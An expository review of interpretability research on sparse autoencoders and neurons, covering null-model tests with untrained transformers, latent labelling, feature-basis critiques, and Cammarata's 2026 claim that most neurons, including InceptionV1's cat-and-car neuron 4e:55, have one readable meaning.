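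Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that each autoencoder design builds in an assumption of this kind. They tested the consequences on artificial clusters of points that stood for concepts. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the concept's cases on which it fires. A perfect detector scores 1. Standard autoencoders scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that no flat boundary could separate. A new design, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from a learned point, scored 1 on both.

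TopK has a different limitation in that it uses the same number of latents, k, for every input. In another test with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variation only if k was larger than the cluster's dimension. It needed eight active latents for the six-dimensional cluster.

Real models seem to represent some concepts as curved shapes. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A dictionary could have a readable latent for each day without showing that the network stores their order as positions on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption that concepts are directions with methods that treat them as points, which together could mark out a curved shape.

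The artificial tests show what an autoencoder will miss if a network has such concepts, but not how many of them the network has. In the tests on real image activations, Hindupur and colleagues used categories that people had already labelled. A non-human feature might not fit any design's assumptions, and this could go unnoticed.

### Readable latents in networks that have learned nothing

Words recur in text, so an autoencoder could find them even if the network did nothing useful with them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on untrained versions of the same models. The untrained versions served as a null model, a comparison case that lacks the learned features a sound method is supposed to find.

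One untrained version had the model's starting weights. Another had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as input to the model. The control was the trained model with fresh random numbers as input for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated inputs.

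They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then judged whether the tokens highlighted in new examples had activated that latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and untrained versions was wider in small models, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that a one-layer model gave clearly better latents than a shuffled copy.

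Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Text may already consist of sparse combinations of many units, and a random network may preserve them. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Multiplying it by a table of random weights W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + z₃(Wd₃) + …

The directions have changed, but the values z₁, z₂ and so on are the same, and most are still zero. If z₁ stands for the word "papers", an autoencoder can find a latent for "papers" after this step.

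The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. In a small test, passing word vectors through a random two-layer network made them easier to rebuild from sparse latents. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and didn't decide between them.

The result is a problem for any argument that infers directly from readable latents that neurons mix human concepts. A neuron in a random network responds to an accidental assortment of words. An autoencoder could divide that neuron's activation into readable parts, such as "papers" and "tasks", even though the network never learned to use either.

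Defenders of dictionary learning can reply that trained networks also yield latents that untrained ones don't. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the untrained versions, it was generally lower, and the latents didn't become more complex with depth. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Latents that cover many words with a common meaning are therefore much better evidence of learned features than single-word latents, which are weak evidence.

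Another reply is that the sparse structure isn't just a product of the sparsity penalty. If activations had no such structure, they should be difficult to reconstruct from a few latents, and reconstruction was often far worse for the random-input control. But untrained networks have sparse structure too, so good reconstruction can't show that training created it.

### Random directions in the dictionary

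In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the network. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, one popular type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but closely recovered only three of the 3,200 directions, while another type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, all four designs tested explained 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

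Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. A third version let the decoder directions move, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. On Gemma 2 2B, this third version scored close to the ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated explanations and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

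These near-ties are weaker evidence than they seem, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of freedom. A direction that has this similarity with its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The third version could therefore learn a great deal. The versions with fully frozen parts mostly did worse. At one setting, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and editing scores fell from about 0.72 to around 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents had explanations that scored above 0.7.

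Even so, a score of 0.6 for editing with random directions is surprisingly high, and it weakens one defence of dictionary learning, which is that interventions on latents have predictable effects. In this test, a successful edit might make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. To make the edit, a program learns which latents to copy from a text about Tokyo. With tens of thousands of latents, the program can find a useful combination even if no single latent matches a feature.

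Changing a single latent, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic latent, is a stricter test. Chanin and colleagues also showed which part of the "short" latent's direction carried the first letter. Such results are evidence only about the latents tested.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried to separate real latents from spurious ones statistically. The test used the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from Pythia 70M and about 4,000 film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. For each latent, Enkhbayar generated a fake one, called a knockoff, with similar correlations to the other latents but no further information about the labels. A classifier then learned to predict the labels from both the real latents and the knockoffs. Each real latent's score, W, was the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's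 weight.

An irrelevant latent should be as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of clear losses gives an estimate of how many wins were luck. Enkhbayar used the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 can have lost by the same margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.09. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can fail this test and still be real. An excellent detector of Arabic script would fail because it doesn't help predict whether a film review is positive. Passing doesn't show that the network uses the latent either, since the classifier predicted labels that people had written, and the test didn't use the network's own output. The error guarantee also assumes that the program modelled the distribution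 of the latents well enough, but it used a bell-shaped distribution, which poorly fits values that are mostly zero.

### Who supplies the label

A person or a language model usually labels a latent by looking at its strongest examples and describing what they have in common. The untrained networks show how this can go wrong, because they have no learned concepts for a label to describe. In one of them, the three strongest examples for a latent contained the token "Stark", from Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. The language model described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Another latent fired on "Christian" in a passage about church leaders and in two mentions of the storyteller Hans Christian Andersen. Its label referred to words with strong associations, "often related to religion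 or technology".

In both cases, "this token" would have been a better label. Heap and colleagues published these as randomly chosen examples and didn't count how often such mistakes occur. But the examples show that a language model can label a latent with a concept when the latent tracks only a string of letters.

Automated scoring may not catch a label that is too broad. Korznikov and colleagues tested each label on 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 random passages that didn't. A latent might fire only on the token "Christian" but have the label "religion". All 50 activating passages would contain the word, so a judge might accept every one as a match. If it did, and only two of the random passages mentioned religion, the label would be right for 98 of the 100 passages. To expose the error, the test would need a sermon that doesn't contain the word "Christian".

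Examples that strongly activate a latent also can't show where it fails to fire. Someone who saw it fire on "sand", "sun" and "seven" would reasonably label it "starts with S", and would discover that it doesn't fire on "short" only by testing that word.

Better sampling can reduce these problems. In the blind ratings from 2023, Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activation, which would reveal many weak or inconsistent responses. Labels also contain some real information, since GPT-5 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy when Gerasimov and colleagues gave it only the written explanations.

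Labelling can still hide non-human features, because a latent that puzzles the labeller gets either a vague description or a low score. Researchers who then select the best-scoring latents will end up with a list of human concepts, even if the full dictionary contained many other features.

### Why a network may not have a single list of features

Bushnaq argues that perhaps no dictionary can contain all of a network's features in a usable form. The standard method assumes that each feature has a single strength, that later parts of the network can read this strength along a direction, and that adding up all the features gives the network's activations. Bushnaq points out that the last assumption doesn't follow from the first two.

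In Bushnaq's example, a language model represents a thousand animals in a space of 50 dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction, perhaps to work out whether someone with an allergy will have a problem. The model uses both the animals and the attributes, so both are features.

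An example with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let size be the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and elephant (0.8, −0.6), since elephants are large and not furry. When the text mentions an elephant, the activation is (0.8, −0.6). We can write it as 1 × elephant, or as 0.8 × size − 0.6 × furriness. Adding all three features at their true strengths gives (1.6, −1.2), twice the actual activation.

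Halving every strength fixes the sum, but the dictionary then misdescribes the computation. A part of the model that just reads the elephant direction would seem to get half its signal from "elephant" and half from size and furriness. In the full example, it would seem connected to all 50 attributes.

An autoencoder with enough latents would probably learn the animals. In the small example, the sparsity penalty is 1 for "elephant" and 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for the two attributes, with a separate latent for "not furry". The part of the model that checks for allergies would then seem to depend on a long list of animals, although it uses only one direction. A smaller dictionary might instead contain the attributes, which would make the elephant facts look complicated. Either list would be readable but would hide features that the model uses.

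Critics replied that this model has no separate concept of an elephant, because it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. They regard the attributes as the real units and "elephant" as just a common combination of them. Bushnaq answered that calling the attributes basic doesn't make the lookup of elephant facts any easier to understand. One could also call the neurons basic, but describing everything in terms of them would be just as unwieldy.

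The example is a thought experiment, and Bushnaq's belief that such cases are common is a guess. The guess rests on the idea that a language model contains many separate circuits, and that there is little reason to expect them all to use the same set of features. If so, one later circuit might combine 4e:55 with other neurons to detect cats, while another might use its response to cats and cars as a single signal. A dictionary that lists "cat" and "car" could then be correct about the first circuit but not the second. Bushnaq proposes starting with the network's computations instead, breaking them into simple circuits, and identifying features by which directions each circuit reads.

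## The view that each neuron has one readable meaning that was missed

Bushnaq proposes starting from a network's own computations instead of a dictionary. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also wants to start from the network itself, and thinks its individual neurons are good enough units for this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's informal essay of 15 October 2026, presents this view as a working hypothesis and corrects *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote.

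On this view, calling a neuron polysemantic often just means that nobody has explained it well yet. Cammarata lists five possible reasons. The tools may be poor, or people may have used them to build poor explanations. The network may have learned badly because of its architecture or training data. The neuron may have branched out in a few related directions as it learned. Or the network may really have packed unrelated things into one neuron to save space. Cammarata used to believe this last explanation, but now considers such cases too rare to hinder research.

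### A V-shape in the cat and car neuron

*Zoom In* explicitly ruled out a "subtle shared feature" behind neuron 4e:55. By 2026 Cammarata had seen the neuron's image grid hundreds of times, but had never spent a few seconds asking what one thing the pictures might have in common. When Cammarata did ask, it seemed obvious almost at once that they all contained a V-shape, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle.

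*New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata adds that fox faces and V-shaped flames activate it. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

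The V-shape description improves on "cat or car", which gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table or a flame. The improvement is larger if Cammarata predicted the response to the pool table before checking, because that prediction could have been wrong. If the pool table was already among the neuron's top images, the description had to cover it anyway.

The dobermann is an awkward case because breeders describe its head as a blunt wedge, which a loose reading of "V-shape" would include. The neuron must be responding to something more specific, perhaps a certain angle or the outline of two upright ears, and a full description would have to specify that feature.

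Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. As Head Topics reports the change, it clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, with the V-shape as the feature they share. That is more cautious than the essay's memorable line that this is "not a cat and car neuron". Two made-up neurons show what is at stake. Each receives a V-shape signal, a cat signal, a car signal and a round-shape signal, all equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise:

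shape-led: a = ReLU(V + 0.5·cat + 0.5·car − round − 0.5)

object-led: a = ReLU(0.5·V + cat + car − round − 0.5)

| Picture | Shape-led neuron | Object-led neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face with a V outline | 1 | 1 |
| Car front with a V outline | 1 | 1 |
| Corner of a pool table | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat with no V in view | 0 | 0.5 |

The two neurons respond identically to the pictures that made 4e:55 famous. They differ on a V with no cat or car, and on a cat or car with no V. The pool table and the flames suggest that 4e:55 is closer to the shape-led neuron. But feature visualization had also produced whiskers, eyes and shiny metal, and whiskers would not increase a pure V detector's response. So the neuron most likely responds mainly to V-shapes, and more strongly when the V belongs to a cat or a car, which fits the revised essay better than the original line. Cat legs, the third item on the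 2020 list, also need an explanation. Two legs can form a V, but someone would have to check that the neuron responds to that shape and not to the fur.

A researcher could settle this by adapting Olah and colleagues' tests of curve detectors. They could draw plain Vs of different widths and orientations, and check whether the neuron's weights combine two slanting edges into a V.

The opposition between V-shapes and round shapes is neater than most. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studied images that excite and inhibit the same InceptionV1 unit at once. In late layers, what excited a unit seemed arbitrarily related to what inhibited it. So even if 4e:55 has one readable meaning when it fires, a neuron is not always suppressed by the natural opposite of what excites it.

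### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

A shared shape can't explain every odd neuron. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases in language models to recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and, during training, adds patterns that extend the ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

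The neuron already responds to "diy" because the word contains "iy". "Do it yourself" appears in much the same contexts as "diy" and is followed by similar text, so a neuron that helps predict the text after one will probably help after the other. Training can then strengthen the connections that make the neuron fire for both. Each step is easy to understand, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find a letter pair and an English phrase that doesn't contain it, and might think they were unrelated.

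Superposition would produce a similar-looking neuron for a different reason. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, two features can share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere, whether or not they resemble each other. Cammarata describes superposition as a second principle of learning that would take over when a network runs out of neurons. The network would then stop grouping related things and start combining unrelated ones. Many different combinations would work about equally well, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from seeing a neuron respond to both cats and cars. Under recursive generalization, the grouping is informative because each response grew out of a neighbouring one.

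The contrast is less clear in the toy models, where compression could also merge two features that always occurred together. The two accounts differ in their predictions about unrelated things, which should share neurons under superposition but not under recursive generalization.

A plausible chain of associations is weak evidence by itself, because a chain with enough steps can link almost anything. Cats can be linked to cars through jaguars and the Jaguar company, which would seem to explain 4e:55 as well as the V-shape does. To check whether a judge is finding real chains, a researcher could add together two random neurons and see how often the same judge finds a chain for the sum.

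Watching a neuron during training is a better safeguard, because the intermediate steps should appear in the right order. If "do it yourself" appeared before "diy", the explanation of the "iy" neuron would be wrong. Cammarata says that following neurons through training has become easier and that the pattern has held up everywhere so far.

The idea goes back to the 2021 paper *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, on the vision system CLIP. Cammarata says it appeared in a subsection that people forgot. The paper also described the Spider-Man neuron. OpenAI said such neurons respond to clusters of abstract concepts around a common theme, and reported that most neurons in the version of CLIP it studied were readily interpretable. Cammarata hadn't watched neurons develop at the time, so the account of how they grew was a guess based on the finished network. Cammarata helped propose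 both explanations of polysemanticity, and the field, including Cammarata, adopted superposition.

### Retraining InceptionV1

The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the network in which the problem first appeared. When researchers first studied it, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new versions, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable.

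If neurons had combined unrelated things because there were too few of them, they should have kept doing so, since the network still had the same number of neurons and the same images to learn from. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds.

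The toy models could hardly have shown this, because in the basic version Elhage and colleagues generated each feature independently, so a small model had no broader category to use instead. In photographs, by contrast, a van and a saloon car share wheels, windows and much of their outline, so a network with too few neurons can save space by ignoring the differences.

Defenders of superposition have two good replies. First, InceptionV1's last layer before the output is an easy place to find clean neurons. It has 1,024 neurons, counting one per channel, and the standard version of its task has 1,000 classes, so a well-trained layer there could come close to giving every class its own neuron. Second, although the smallest networks are a harder test, a 300-fold range in the number of weights might mean only about a 17-fold range in neurons per layer, because the weights between two layers grow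 with the square of their width.

The other reply is that architecture can affect how much a network compresses, as Chaudhari and colleagues found with mixture-of-experts models. An architectural change might have removed superposition from InceptionV1, in which case the old network's neurons really were mixtures.

Cammarata answers this by retraining the original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and following its least legible neurons through training. These neurons began responding to new things that were sensibly related to what they already responded to, as the "iy" neuron did. On this account, neurons in a badly trained network extend their responses too far. This evidence is more direct than the before-and-after comparison, although it rests on a judgement that each new response was close to an earlier one.

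Elhage and colleagues suggested defining a feature as whatever a large enough network reliably dedicates a neuron to. Under that definition, the disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature. If large networks have separate neurons for vans and saloons, a small network's car neuron mixes two features, yet nobody would call the mixture arbitrary or find it hard to read. For 4e:55, it would be informative to check whether larger versions of the network keep a neuron for V-shapes or have only neurons for pointed cat faces and angled car fronts.

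### The car circuit

Calling neuron 4e:55 a V detector doesn't explain the other example in *Zoom In*, a car feature that seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. That circuit is better evidence for superposition than 4e:55 is.

Superposition also requires a later neuron to read the car back from the dog neurons it was spread across, using weights that make the car's contributions add up and the dogs' cancel out. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. The circuit was the only one of its kind that *Zoom In* showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. As far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published a second.

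Cammarata explains the dog neurons' response to cars as ordinary generalization and composition. He reports finding more than a hundred "generalized pose neurons" in InceptionV1, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. A neuron for things that face left at an angle would naturally take input from both a car detector and a dog detector. Someone who expected every neuron to correspond to a noun, and who saw mostly dogs in its top images, would describe it as a dog neuron with some cars mixed in. Cammarata recommends trying to describe a difficult neuron without using any groups of nouns.

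The absence of anything that reads the feature back is a serious problem for the original interpretation, since a network stores a feature in order to use it later. It doesn't affect the evidence from language models, such as Gurnee and colleagues' three "social security" neurons or the harmful "utions" connection in Anthropic's tiny model. Neither example quite matches what Cammarata asks for, which is a clean neuron whose feature is spread over mixed neurons and then recovered by a later layer. But both are reasons not to conclude from one failed example that compression never happens.

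### How many neurons have one job?

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata found similar results in much larger models, with up to trillions of parameters.

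Counting the positive and negative poles separately makes sense for a model like Qwen3, whose neurons can send negative values to later layers. A ReLU network like InceptionV1 replaces those values with zero. The practice has a precedent in OpenAI's 2021 CLIP paper, which credits Cammarata with discovering that negative values are often interpretable when read before the ReLU removes them. Still, it makes the count more favourable to the view that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that fires positively for French cooking and negatively for tax law would count as two clean poles, despite having two unrelated meanings. With about 90% of poles clean, only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main meaning at each pole if the two poles were independent.

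The result also depends on how weak an activation is counted. The model has a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines of the period. Suppose its strongest activation is 10, and it reaches at least 6 for the ship, about 3 for other voyages and about 1 for steam engines. The neuron then has one meaning if the cut-off is half the maximum, and three related meanings if it is a tenth. Cammarata acknowledges this problem and says that early readers felt lost without at least a rough number.

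A cut-off that favours strong activations could hide real mixtures. Many mixed neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy model would have counted as having one meaning. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven" probably would have too, because its top examples were mostly German words with the same beginning. Cammarata replies that weak activations are mostly responses to related things. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to people around him and to MAGA hats.

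Some neurons seem to have extra meanings because of the tools used to study them. Many of the seemingly unrelated places where the Titanic neuron fired came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In another model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings and some Bengali, and thought it must finally be an arbitrary mixture. But the strings decoded to "pr" words, and the Bengali also contained "pr" when translated.

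These cases are persuasive individually, but the procedure behind them is biased toward finding a single meaning. A researcher who finds two unrelated responses keeps looking, and stops on finding a connection. The audit's categories have the same bias, since a neuron with two unrelated functions can only be classed as "not yet understood". Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* (2026) notes that Cammarata partly blames earlier failures on evaluation methods that could mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. The new counts are open to the same error, and random sums of neurons would be a useful control here too.

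GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of them, or roughly 5,200, interpretable by its most generous measure. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning.

With 500 neurons, chance alone would move the new figure by only about four percentage points either way. But the two percentages measure different things. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activations, and the score depended on how accurate the predictions were. The new figure is the share of neurons judged to have one main meaning. A neuron could easily be judged to have one main meaning and still get a low prediction score. If the explanation of the Titanic neuron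 were "the Titanic", the language model would predict no activity for other voyages, and its predictions would be poor if most of the neuron's activity came from those.

GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so all of the increase must come from better tools and a different standard, in unknown proportions. Scoring the new explanations by the old method would show how much of the gain remains. The jump from 1.7% to Qwen's 90% is even harder to interpret, because the two figures come from different models and the Qwen figure counts poles instead of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the essay and the reactions to it in a newsletter, also warned that this comparison isn't "apples-to-apples".

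Other researchers had reported unfavourable results for neurons long before the 2023 project. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and that Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Cammarata could attribute the first result to old networks and tools. The second may not conflict with the new audit, since "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" would be three patterns in Geva's count but one job with offshoots in the audit.

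### Objections from other researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The International Business Times quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata partly concedes the point about standards, since the exact percentage depends on choices such as whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. But Cammarata doesn't think the exact percentage matters much, and considers it more important why things share a neuron. Cammarata would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with "a few grouped meanings", and thinks the grouping is probably no problem for the network, because those meanings are similar to each other as far as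 the network is concerned.

This reply changes the claim from "each neuron has one readable meaning" to "each neuron's meanings belong together". The new claim is easier to defend and still excludes arbitrary packing, but it needs different evidence. People can judge whether two idioms are similar, but finding out whether a network treats them as similar requires looking at what its later layers do with them. Cammarata left the technical details for a companion paper.

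Nanda's other objection is that even if researchers can make sense of much of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have found everything. In a fanciful example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The concern is serious because GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many to check one by one. Nanda argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits.

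Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as it accumulates, because each explained neuron limits what the neurons connected to it could mean, as each answer in a crossword limits the answers that cross it. Cammarata argues that larger models also help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. It may therefore be easier to map a whole network than to search it for something as vague as "deception". Cammarata calls the most optimistic version of this view, that such work is most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative". Nanda's objection does not affect the narrower claim that each neuron has one readable meaning. A network's neurons could all be readable while its plans remained obscure, just as the word "pawn" is easy to explain to someone who can't follow a chess game.

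Reactions to the essay were divided. Several OpenAI employees praised it as a historic event. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who said that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were meanwhile saying it was fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, responded with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz had the impression that Yudkowsky had become slightly less pessimistic, "but not all that much".

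Mowshowitz took a middle position, treating the essay as important evidence that more neurons have a central concept than most people thought, but not accepting Cammarata's further claim that nearly all do. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. The retrained networks, and the neurons that seemed to have several meanings but turned out on closer study to have one, show that researchers gave up on many neurons too early. The claim about nearly all neurons depends on counts, and critics have good reason to question the standard used in them.

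### Is a V-shape a human concept?

The re-reading of 4e:55 as "V-shape" contradicts only part of the non-human view. According to that view, cat faces and car fronts share a single property that the network uses and people fail to notice. By Cammarata's account, people who knew the neuron well did fail to notice it for years. The view was wrong only in its further claim that the property has no short description in human concepts, since "V-shape" is a short and familiar one.

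Neuron 4e:55 did not change when Cammarata named the shape. If it had counted as a non-human feature before October 2026 and a human one afterwards, the label would have depended on researchers' progress. The label for high-low frequency detectors would have changed in the same way when Olah and colleagues worked out what they did.

It may be more accurate to call the V-shape a named microfeature. The property cuts across everyday categories, as the sound features in Smolensky's example cut across words, and it applies to some wedge-shaped things but not to a dobermann's face. Other neurons need longer descriptions. Cammarata describes one that tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and says that neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common. Any adult can recognise that feeling, though English has no word for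 it. Mowshowitz compares such neurons to German compound words.

Cammarata has also become less attached to the idea that neurons stand for things. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), Cammarata rejects the old picture of neurons as "human-shaped nouns" and asks what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Hyperdimensional illustrates the general point with an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, seemingly unrelated things that Italy manufactures or grows. The newsletter suggests there is no reason why a map of concepts formed by predicting text should match one formed during a human childhood.

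An experiment could test how well the name "V-shape" describes what 4e:55 detects. One group of people would get only the name, while another would study a few hundred pictures with the neuron's activations but no description. Both groups would then predict the neuron's response to new pictures. If the first group did as well as the second, "V-shape" would be an adequate human concept for what the neuron detects. If the second group did much better, the name would be a useful hint at a property that people can learn from examples but haven't yet put into words, like the chess concepts that the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

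## Does the network use a neuron's different responses separately?

An experiment on how well people predict 4e:55's responses would test the name "V-shape", but it wouldn't show how InceptionV1 uses the neuron's output. The four readings differ on this. If 4e:55 is a compressed mixture, later layers should use its cat firings and its car firings as two separate signals, with other neurons' activity distinguishing them. If it detects one property, whether or not people can name it, later layers should use all its firings in the same way. Sceptics of dictionary learning needn't predict either result, but the second would support their suspicion that the method creates the split into "cat" and "car".

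### What later layers can do with one number

Suppose a neuron n has an activation of 1 for both a cat's face and the front of a car. A second neuron has the value 1 for fur, and a third has the value 1 for shiny metal. Two units in a later layer could compute

cat unit = ReLU(n + fur − 1)

car unit = ReLU(n + metal − 1)

For the cat, the cat unit's value is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the car unit's is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For the car, the values are reversed. Ablating n (here, setting its activation to zero) switches off the cat unit in the cat picture and the car unit in the car picture. If a later unit took input only from n, perhaps to detect anything pointed, the ablation would affect that unit the same way in both pictures.

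Ablation can therefore show whether later layers treat a neuron's firings alike. It is less good at proving that a neuron is a mixture, because the same two formulas also describe a network in which n detects V-shapes. A V with fur is probably a cat, and a V with metal is probably a car. Removing n would again damage the cat signal in one picture and the car signal in the other, even though n detects a single feature that helps identify both.

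A better sign of a mixture is that other neurons cancel a false signal from the neuron. Elhage and colleagues found this in a toy network they trained to compute absolute values, where a second neuron suppressed a mixed neuron's false signal. If a neuron simply detected an ingredient shared by several concepts, the network shouldn't need a dedicated neuron to undo its effects. The case for calling 4e:55 a mixture would be strong if its cat and car firings had different effects and other neurons cancelled its signal to the cat circuits when the picture showed a car.

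### Why the strongest inputs can't decide

Researchers usually describe a neuron based on the inputs that activate it most. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining polysemantic neurons in language models, treats a neuron's high-activation texts as a mixture of several groups. It looks for a separate explanation of each group and scores each one by how well it predicts the neuron's activation on new data.

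A method like this would sort the top inputs of neuron n into cats and cars both in the network with a cat unit and a car unit and in the network that only detects pointed things, because the two networks differ only in the weights after the neuron. Better explanations of the two groups wouldn't help tell the networks apart.

Language models make it easier to study a neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If the vector is w and the activation is 2, the neuron adds 2w. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. The neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of w, so it can't add a "cat" vector on one occasion and a "car" vector on another.

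Subtraction is common in recent models because their neurons are gated. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, a gate value g and an input value u, and combines them as

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Its output is close to its input g when g is large and positive, and slightly below zero when g is negative.

| Gate g | Input u | Activation a | Effect on the stream |
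|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | adds w strongly |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | subtracts w strongly |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | subtracts w weakly |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | adds w weakly |

Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool for analysing such neurons, and note that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. A researcher who looked only at large positive activations would miss three of those combinations.

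A neuron's output also needn't match what it detects. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared 12 models and found that early and middle layers tend to enrich the residual stream, while later layers tend to deplete it. A late neuron that fires for a concept may therefore reduce that concept's presence in the stream, and the inputs that activate the neuron most would not reveal this.

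### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, re-examined the case against neurons by reading neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this technique to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

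Their main finding is that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

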